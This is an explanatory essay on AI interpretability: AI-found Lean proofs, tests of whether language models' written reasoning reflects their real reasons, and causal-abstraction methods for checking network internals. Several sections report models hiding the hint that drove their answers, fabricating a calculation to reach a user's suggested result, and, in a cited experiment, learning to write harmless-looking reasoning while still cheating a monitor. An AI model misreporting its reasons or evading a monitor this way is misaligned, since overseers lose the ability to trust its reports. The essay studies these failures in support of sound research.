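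When nobody knows the steps in advance, as in the search for a proof, a program can still check each step the model proposes. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting every step right is less than 1 in 10^36. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, it needs about 1,100 attempts on average. A checker also helps with hard steps. If the model gets a step right only one time in ten, the right answer will usually lose a vote, but with a checker the model needs about ten attempts on average. Finding a real proof is harder, since a valid step may lead nowhere.

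Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025.

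Neural networks produced this explicit argument, and Lean verified every step. The models had found the proof before they translated it, so Lean apparently confirmed the argument instead of guiding the search. The strongest models can therefore sustain a long and original chain of reasoning, which no one would expect from the results for small models without tools. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already described solutions to ten research problems, which the model also translated into Lean afterwards. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices.

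Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in translating the conjecture produces no error message, and the result is a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A person still has to read the statement, though that is far less work than reading the proof.

A verified proof may also explain very little. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the write-up of one of OpenAI's results covered routine preparation at length, then introduced its crucial idea deep in the paper without comment. Yuen wrote that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI described its October manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

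Even a proof that everybody understands explains only why the theorem is true, not what led the network to try that approach or how many others it tried and dropped.

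## Whether a language model's written reasons are its real ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When a user asks how it got the answer, it writes that it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Anthropic's researchers traced the calculation inside the network, so we can compare the written reason with the real one.

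The trace, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes for general readers, has two parallel paths that meet at the end:

1. **Rough size.** Some internal patterns respond when one number is near 36 and the other is near 60. They favour answers near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Other patterns respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They favour answers that end in 5.
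3. **Combination.** The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The trace contains no carried 1. The model's account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it is mostly not the reason the model answered 95. Only the sum of 6 and 9 appears in both the account and the trace.

Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. It had no such text to copy when learning to add "in its head", and training produced whatever method worked.

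The trace may be incomplete, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. But the researchers also tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. In a journal citation where the model needed the same sum to predict a year, they replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the path works as described.

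The model wrote this explanation after its answer, too late to affect it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be the real reason, but it can also be made up. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8. According to the trace, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach that answer. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it got the correct result whatever the user suggested.

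Making sense of one such trace takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most studies of written reasons use quicker tests.

### Planting a hint

One of these tests gives the model a reason that the researchers know about in advance:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
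4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the remaining cases, the model would have answered differently without the hint, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits a cause of the answer.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with published weights. These models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, at 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, at 39.7%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

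The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The higher average does not show that models became more likely to acknowledge hints between 2025 and 2026. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% earlier, and got 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledging one, and the provider may have updated the model.

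The choice of grader can change the result almost as much. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method accepted any chain that contained key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the second method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the first. Presumably many chains mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as the result of independent analysis.

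People who read only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Explanations that models write after answering can be even worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told four small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three of them then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four cited the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%.

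The hint test covers only one, artificial cause of an answer. A model may acknowledge the professor and still misreport every other cause. It may also omit the professor even though it used all the steps it wrote down and the hint only decided a close choice at the end.

### Editing the written steps

Researchers can also test the steps by changing one and seeing what happens to the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers and introduced an error into one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything that followed and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

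For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the results depended on how hard the problems were for the model:

| Problems | Accuracy without edits | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In school maths, the model silently ignored the error 94.5% of the time. It could apparently solve these problems without the steps it had written. The edits to the maths problems differed in kind from the other edits, which could have distorted the comparison, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems. On these, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time.

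A low figure doesn't always mean that the written steps have no effect on the answer. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3" has processed the faulty step and rejected it. Conversely, a model may follow an error on a hard problem because it fails to detect it. Jia and Mu conclude that chains of thought are a poor basis for monitoring, because they provide no signal on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the errors spread before anyone can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems overstated, since a monitor can read the chain before anyone acts on the answer.

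*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted whole arguments for a wrong answer into the reasoning of 12 models. For an output to count as faithful, the inserted argument had to make some difference, and the model's reasoning, explanation and answer had to agree unless the model explained why it had changed course. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because their parts disagreed. Failures were most common in maths and code, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its faithfulness. The standard is strict, however, because a model fails it by silently ignoring a bad argument and giving the right answer.

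### Changing the internal states behind a step

When researchers edit a written reasoning step, the model may react to the odd text instead of using the step as it normally would. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) avoided this by leaving the text alone and changing the network's internal states.

Their puzzles use invented words. Suppose the prompt lists these facts, among others:

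- The guide of Blick is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Tove.
- The rival of Marn is Sessel.

The researchers ask the model to name the rival of Blick's guide. It writes "Grunkum" as its first step and "Tove" as its answer. They then run a second version in which Blick's guide is Marn, and copy the internal states at the word "Marn" into the first run at the word "Grunkum", leaving the text unchanged. If the answer changes to "Sessel", Marn's rival, the written step was carrying information to the answer. If it stays "Tove", the model got the answer some other way.

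This is an interchange intervention, which has its own formal theory. It is a stricter test than most edits because the experimenter predicts which new answer should appear. Random damage to the network might change "Tove" to something else, but would rarely produce "Sessel".

| | Internal swap changes the answer as predicted | Text edit changes the answer as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 88.2% |
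| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 67.6% |

For Qwen3-4B, copying the same states to a random place in the text produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. So about three-quarters of the model's written steps seem to matter. The true share may be higher, because even swapping the states of the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. In a matched comparison, 111 answers changed only with the text edit and 14 only with the internal swap. Part of this gap could arise because they made the swap at the eighth of the network's 36 layers, so the earlier layers still held the original word and the model could use it.

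The two studies' results differ on whether steps matter more on harder problems. Jia and Mu found that they do. In the puzzles with invented words, as the number of steps rose from two to six, Qwen3-4B's figure stayed between 75% and 79%, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4% to 29.7%. These figures cover only runs in which the model answered correctly, so on the longest puzzles the smaller model often got the right answer without relying on the step it had written.

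The kind of problem may explain some of the disagreement. Gemma can solve easy school maths problems without its written steps, but becomes less able to as the problems get harder. A model can't know in advance who guides Blick, so even a short puzzle requires looking things up. This doesn't explain why the smaller model's steps matter less in longer puzzles. Both studies used small models, so their figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

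Internal tests can also mislead. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the expert's opinion was affecting their explanations, and in one model found a direction that seemed to represent that opinion. Changing this direction had a clear effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Without this comparison, the result would have looked like good evidence that the explanation drew on the real cause.

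### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Each of these tests checks something different, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions that a chain of thought should meet:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If we can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step fails.
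- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the written reasoning and not from some other source that the reasoning covers up.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning includes all the important causes of the answer.
- **Soundness.** The steps meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law.

Their example is a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. In one failure, the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model goes through the same steps but ends with 32. The answer no longer depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning is incomplete because it doesn't mention the line that the model copied. In another, the model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 in the sum without comment and gets 30. The written steps would give 33, so something unwritten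 must have produced the 30.

For an explanation to be complete, Barez and colleagues ask for a correct causal abstraction, a simpler causal model that gets the important factors and their relationships right. The explanation doesn't have to list every multiplication in the network. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails this standard because it leaves out the rough estimate of the sum.

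Relevance, dependence and completeness seem to be enough to make an explanation faithful, even if the reasoning it reports is unsound. A bank could use a foolish formula and report it exactly, and the report would faithfully explain a bad decision. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and say that soundness is not strictly required, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness matters for judging whether the decision was good.

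They doubt that current language models can meet these conditions consistently. A network often reaches an answer by several routes at once. For example, many heuristics support "158" as the answer to 226 − 68. A chain of thought, however, presents one step after another. If one route fails, another may produce the same answer, so deleting a written step may not change the answer.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject and found that 21.7% made claims that depended on the chain being faithful, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the first version of their paper, put the share at almost 25%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because in a sample of 100 papers also classified by hand, GPT-4o found such claims in ten where the human reader did not.

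### Whether a partial record is good enough

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks critics hold chains of thought to too high a standard. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain at face value. But developers who monitor a model need enough information to notice when something is wrong, which may not require knowing every cause of every answer. METR's experiments suggest that chains of thought may provide that information.

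METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning. If a task is too long for the model to do internally, such as working out an elaborate plan to cheat, it has to write down some of the work, and a monitor can read it. Copying a professor's answer from a hint takes no planning, so hint tests may be a bad guide to how well monitoring works on the behaviour that worries people most.

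This argument is convincing for monitoring only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for chains of thought that a monitor approved of. The model learned to write harmless-looking chains of thought while it continued to cheat.

The argument is weaker when somebody is owed an explanation. A chain of thought is useful for monitoring if it reveals most of the serious problems, but someone turned down by a bank needs to know what decided their own case. EU law entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". If three-quarters of the steps in a chain of thought are right, the applicant still can't tell from it which steps to dispute.

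### People misreport their reasons too

People don't always know their own reasons either. In one study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, passers-by judged the quality of items of clothing laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the item on the far right, even though the researchers had randomized the order. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

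This resembles a hint test, with position as the hint. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such results and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people explaining a choice mostly name whatever would plausibly cause a choice like that. If so, a shopper who praises the fabric is doing what Claude did with the carried 1, giving a sensible general account instead of describing what happened in this case.

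Philosophers still disagree about what the clothing study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what it is supposed to reveal. One could say, for instance, that the shoppers knew which item they liked and were wrong only about what made them like it.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of machines than of people, from whom we accept such explanations. First, in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its aims out of its written reasoning, which doesn't normally happen to people. Third, we are free to inspect a network's internal states, but not a person's thoughts.

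The last reply is the most persuasive, though inspection is still slow and incomplete. The first reply depends on how people use the model, since a bank could check a model's explanations as carefully as it checks a loan officer's.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write chains of thought that let a reader predict what the model would have done in a different case. With hints, which they call cues, the method works like this:

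1. Take a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second model the first version with its chain of thought and answer, and have it predict the answer to the version without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its chain to be open about the cue, and try again up to ten times.
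5. Train the first model to write more like the chains that led to correct predictions and less like the ones that didn't.

A model could score well on a simpler test by attributing every answer to the cue. Hase and Potts therefore measure both the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detects and the share of other answers that it correctly classifies as not driven by the cue. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a model that always or never attributes its answers to the cue scores zero.

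Training raised this score by about 35 points. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's cue-driven answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Instructions alone helped much less. With the best prompt Hase and Potts tried, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower than its trained version.

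In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The user adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, GPT-OSS-120B reasons that eating the donut was minor and answers no. After training, it writes that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no.

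The trained model follows the user's opinion as much as before, because the training rewards it for reporting the influence, not for resisting it. Readers can now see that its answer isn't independent. But the test measures only whether the chain of thought predicts the model's other answers, and a model could pass by learning to add an accurate remark that doesn't affect its decision. Scientist AI, a proposed design, would require explanations to affect the predictions themselves.

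The second model's predictions improved much less, by about 2 points, when the second question was a more general variation, such as one that asked about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four sets of questions, this improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better chains of thought.

Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a planted comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The models did learn to report kinds of cue they had not seen in training, but Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and the more general variations. A bank that trained its model this way would still have to test separately whether the model reports when it relies on an applicant's postcode.

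## Testing an explicit causal model against a network's internals

A researcher who doesn't trust a network's written reasons can write down a causal model of what the network does and test it by experiment. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and change every number inside it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out that this avoids the usual obstacle in causal research, unobserved variables. The hard part is finding a simple description of so many numbers.

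Their example is a network that takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs the sum. A person might add the first two and then the third, which gives this causal model:

- S = a + b
- output = S + c

The network's correct answers don't show that it computes S, since it could also add b and c first, or all three at once. An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record its state at the place thought to hold S.
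2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but insert the recorded state at that place.
3. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction. S should now be 9 instead of 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

Researchers have used similar swaps to study arithmetic heuristics and written reasoning steps. In this method, an explicit causal model predicts the result of every swap.

An output of 12 doesn't settle the matter, because (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than (1, 2, 3) in every position. If the place held b + c, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. A state from (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

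| What the place holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| a + b | 13 |
| a + c | 15 |
| b + c | 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |

Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the prediction is right for every pair, and the same test succeeds for the place that carries c, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it correctly predicts how interventions on the network's internals change its output. The model then gives a reason for an output. For example, the network answered 12 because S was 9 and c was 3.

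A common alternative to swaps is a probe, a small program trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. A probe might find c at the place that holds S, even if the network never uses the copy of c stored there. Swaps avoid this mistake because they measure only what changes the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute.

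### A score for partial success

Large networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. A network can score badly on this measure without ever giving a wrong answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes:

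- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
- the answer is "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1

When both statements are true, the total is 1.05. Otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is right on all four inputs.

The hypothesis is that H1 holds p and H2 holds q. Suppose we run the network with only q true, but insert the value of H1 from a run with only p true. Both statements are now true in the causal model, so it predicts "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Each of the two units has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which gives 32 swaps. The prediction fails for 6 of them, so the score is 81.25%.

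The network fails because each unit also carries a little information about the other statement. But no real input produces H1 = 0.45 together with H2 = 0.5, so it is unclear how much we can learn from this failure about the network in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the general problem of swaps that push a network into states that real inputs don't produce.

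### Finding the state to swap

In a distributed representation, no single unit holds S or p, so swapping whole units may miss the variable altogether. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "p and q", which answers "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8:

- H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
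- H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

If we run the network with only q true and insert the value of H1 from a run with both true, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The network outputs "false", but the causal model predicts "true".

This network does represent p and q. If we draw p and q as a point on a sheet of paper, the network has only rotated the point by 20 degrees. We can rotate the point back, swap the first coordinate, and rotate it forward again. H1 is then 0.60 and H2 is 1.28, so the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true". With these rotations, every swap gives the predicted result.

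In a real network the internal state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and error:

1. Start with an arbitrary rotation, and assign some of the rotated coordinates to each variable in the causal model.
2. Swap one variable's coordinates between two inputs, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

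The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and coordinates that belong to no variable keep their values. The researcher normally decides how many coordinates each variable gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns this number too.

Geiger and colleagues used the method on a network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether w = x and y = z have the same truth value. The search matched the two comparisons to locations inside the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

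It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The causal model had a single yes-or-no variable for the entailment. But closer inspection showed that the state the search had found could be divided into one part for each word. The language model had apparently stored the two words separately, so swapping both also swapped the relation between them. The states in the network that compared pairs could not be divided this way. So even a perfect score can leave it unclear whether a network has already computed a result or has only stored the information needed to compute it.

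### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used these tools to choose between two accounts of how language models compare measurements:

- **Conversion.** The model puts both quantities on a common scale, so that 110 cm becomes 1.1 m, and compares 1.1 with 1.2.
- **Separate cues.** The number 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours 110 cm. A metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours 1.2 m. The model gives each cue a weight and goes with the stronger side.

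Each cue is a heuristic, since the larger number or the larger unit alone often points to the wrong answer.

The correct answer depends on a margin, calculated with logarithms to base 10. For this question it is

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. A negative margin means that the second quantity is larger, and a margin near zero means that the two are close. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% when the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

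Both accounts could explain why close comparisons are harder. To tell them apart, the researchers fitted formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers the first quantity to the second. Each formula is a weighted sum of the features that matter under one account. They fitted the weights on 20,000 comparisons and tested the formulas on 5,000 others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the model's preference that a formula explains, for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. "Close" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

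| Features in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The formula in the last row uses signed cues, which record the direction of a difference but not its size. So it makes the same prediction for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the correct answers differ. Its good fit in close comparisons suggests that the model often favors the same answer for both.

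A weighted sum may be an unfair test of the conversion account, because a model that converted perfectly might switch abruptly from strongly preferring one side to strongly preferring the other as the margin crossed zero, which a straight line can't capture. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with S-shaped curves. With these curves, the correct margin gave the best fit over all comparisons, but it still fitted the close comparisons poorly.

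Next they used distributed alignment search to see whether the model's internals contain the variables that each account requires. They learned a separate rotation for each account. Every test took values from two other questions and inserted them into a third. Suppose the two questions are "500 cm or 1 km?" and "3 cm or 20 m?":

- On the separate-cues account, the swap takes the number comparison from the first question, where the ratio is 500 to 1, and the unit comparison from the second, where it is 1 to 100. The number comparison is stronger, so the model should now choose the first quantity.
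- On the conversion account, the swap takes the first length from the first question, 5 m, and the second length from the second question, 20 m. The model should choose the second quantity.

They scored each account by how often its own predictions came true. In a version that matched the difficulty of the swaps across accounts, the averages over three layers were:

| Variables swapped | Interchange intervention accuracy |
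|---|---|
| Number comparison and unit comparison | 89.1% |
| First length and second length, on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number comparison and each of the two units | 80.5% |
| Both numbers and both units, separately | 77.7% |

With random rotations instead of learned ones, swaps of the number and unit comparisons succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. The same ranking appeared in models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

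The swaps support only part of the heuristic account. They indicate that the network handles numbers and units separately, but the evidence that it does so crudely comes from the fitted formulas. Comparing the two separately can still be exact. For example, 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm because 110 is only about 92 times 1.2, while a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre. The causal model behind the swaps uses exact differences of this kind. The score of 80.8% for converted lengths is also well above chance. Sasaki and colleagues accept that they have not identified the mechanism uniquely, and that exact and heuristic calculation may coexist in one network.

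If the separate-cues account is right, a model that wrongly answers "110 cm" does so because the larger number outweighed the larger unit. This explanation applies only to models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and then compared that length with 46.431 mm.

### Training a network to obey a causal model

Researchers can also choose the causal model first and train the network to follow it. Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, interchange intervention training, in a 2021 paper. The researcher decides which part of the network should hold each variable. During training, the program performs swaps, compares the network's output with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights fixed and looks for the part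 of the network that holds each variable. In the 2021 paper's small "p and q" network, a single adjustment raised the score from 81.25% to 100%.

They also tried the method on a harder task with pictures of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. They kept certain digits out of certain positions in the training pictures, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and then tested whether the network could handle these combinations.

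| Training | Correct answers on the test | Interchange intervention accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus new pictures made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps, including between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps, but only within the same position | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that the improvement came from swaps between positions. Such a swap can copy the internal state for a 2 at the bottom right into the place for the top right, so the network is trained with a 2 where no training picture has one. Without these swaps, the method was useless on the test. The network needed to learn that a 2 means the same thing in every position, and exchanging digits in the pictures taught this nearly as well.

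The stronger argument for the method is that it makes the network's internals match a model that people can read. Geiger and colleagues also trained a language model to judge how two sentences are logically related. With extra examples but no swaps, the model's answers were perfect but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. Training with swaps brought both accuracies close to 100%.

This training method did not reduce accuracy on the training pictures, which was 99.6%, compared with 99.1% for standard training. However, someone must supply a correct causal model, and the program needs the right value of every variable it swaps. Each swap also requires running the network on two inputs. The results also depended on which layer held the variable. For the pictures, layers near the output did not work, while the language model did worse when the variable was in its first few layers.

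Some tasks remained hard. In one test, the network had to turn commands into movements on a grid. With standard training, it never succeeded when the commands required new directions. Adding swaps alone raised the success rate to 0.3%. Also training the network to make the variables easy to read from its internal state raised the rate to 14.7%.

A bank could use this method to make a network that reads applicants' letters represent income in a fixed place, so that do(income = 85) could be carried out by changing the value there. The bank would need to know the incomes of the people who wrote the training letters. It would also have to check that the network did not infer income from postcodes elsewhere and use that estimate instead.

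### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple kind of map between a network's internal state and the variables of a causal model. The definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto practically any network that performs the task.

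A strange but valid way for the network that adds three digits to get the sum a + b + c is to compute D = a − c and then D + b + 2c. By the theorem, some map makes the network pass every swap test for this algorithm too, whatever the network actually computes. This is possible because the proof assumes that each input produces a different internal state in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm requires after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that output. The network then passes the test even though the map is carrying out the algorithm.

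The proof also assumes that every layer can produce every possible output, that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task. The first two assumptions seem reasonable for large networks. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that they did not need the third.

Researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested finds the repeated name and outputs the other. When they used a complicated map between the algorithm and the network's internals, the algorithm fitted language models with random weights, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have been following the algorithm.

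The theorem doesn't apply to methods that allow only rotations, as in the study of measurements. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, such maps fit almost perfectly only when the model had finished training. But using only rotations means assuming that networks store information in a form a rotation can separate, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's number dials are one reason to doubt that they always do. Sutter and colleagues recommend using simple maps when there is reason to believe this assumption, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to balance the two.

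The complicated maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the data used to learn the maps. This suggests that they had memorized facts about particular names. A researcher who tests only on new sentences with the same names would miss the problem.

Even a good score doesn't rule out rival explanations. Sutter and colleagues note that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that many algorithms can fit the same network, so the tests can't single out one explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise treat a good fit as necessary but not sufficient. They propose a test of whether two networks use the same method, without having to identify that method. They change parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the two networks' internal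 states resemble each other as closely as those of variants of a single network do.

On a name task like the one with Juana, GPT-2 models of different sizes scored 0.73 for similarity to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13, which fits earlier findings that they use different mechanisms. A researcher could therefore study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. Somebody still has to work out the explanation for the small model, because the comparison doesn't produce a rule.

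### Sorting the inputs

A score of 78% could mean that an account sometimes fails on every kind of input, or that it works for some kinds and fails for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method for telling these cases apart in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained a small language model to compute the logical formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. The model was right 99.7% of the time. At one place inside it, the hypothesis that the state held the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%.

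The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model gets right, so that errors in the explanation don't get mixed up with errors in the task.
2. Find the best place for the variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them work as predicted in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a second program to predict which group a new input belongs to, and see which features it uses.

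"A and B" was always false in the group that the hypothesis explained well, so the final answer there was C. "A and B" was always true in the remaining inputs. Swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. The place apparently held C, which looks like the final answer as long as "A and B" doesn't change.

A rough calculation supports this. If the place holds only C, a swap fails when C is false in the inserted state and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. The chance of this is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%, so a state that never contains the final answer would still score about 81%, close to the 78% the researchers measured.

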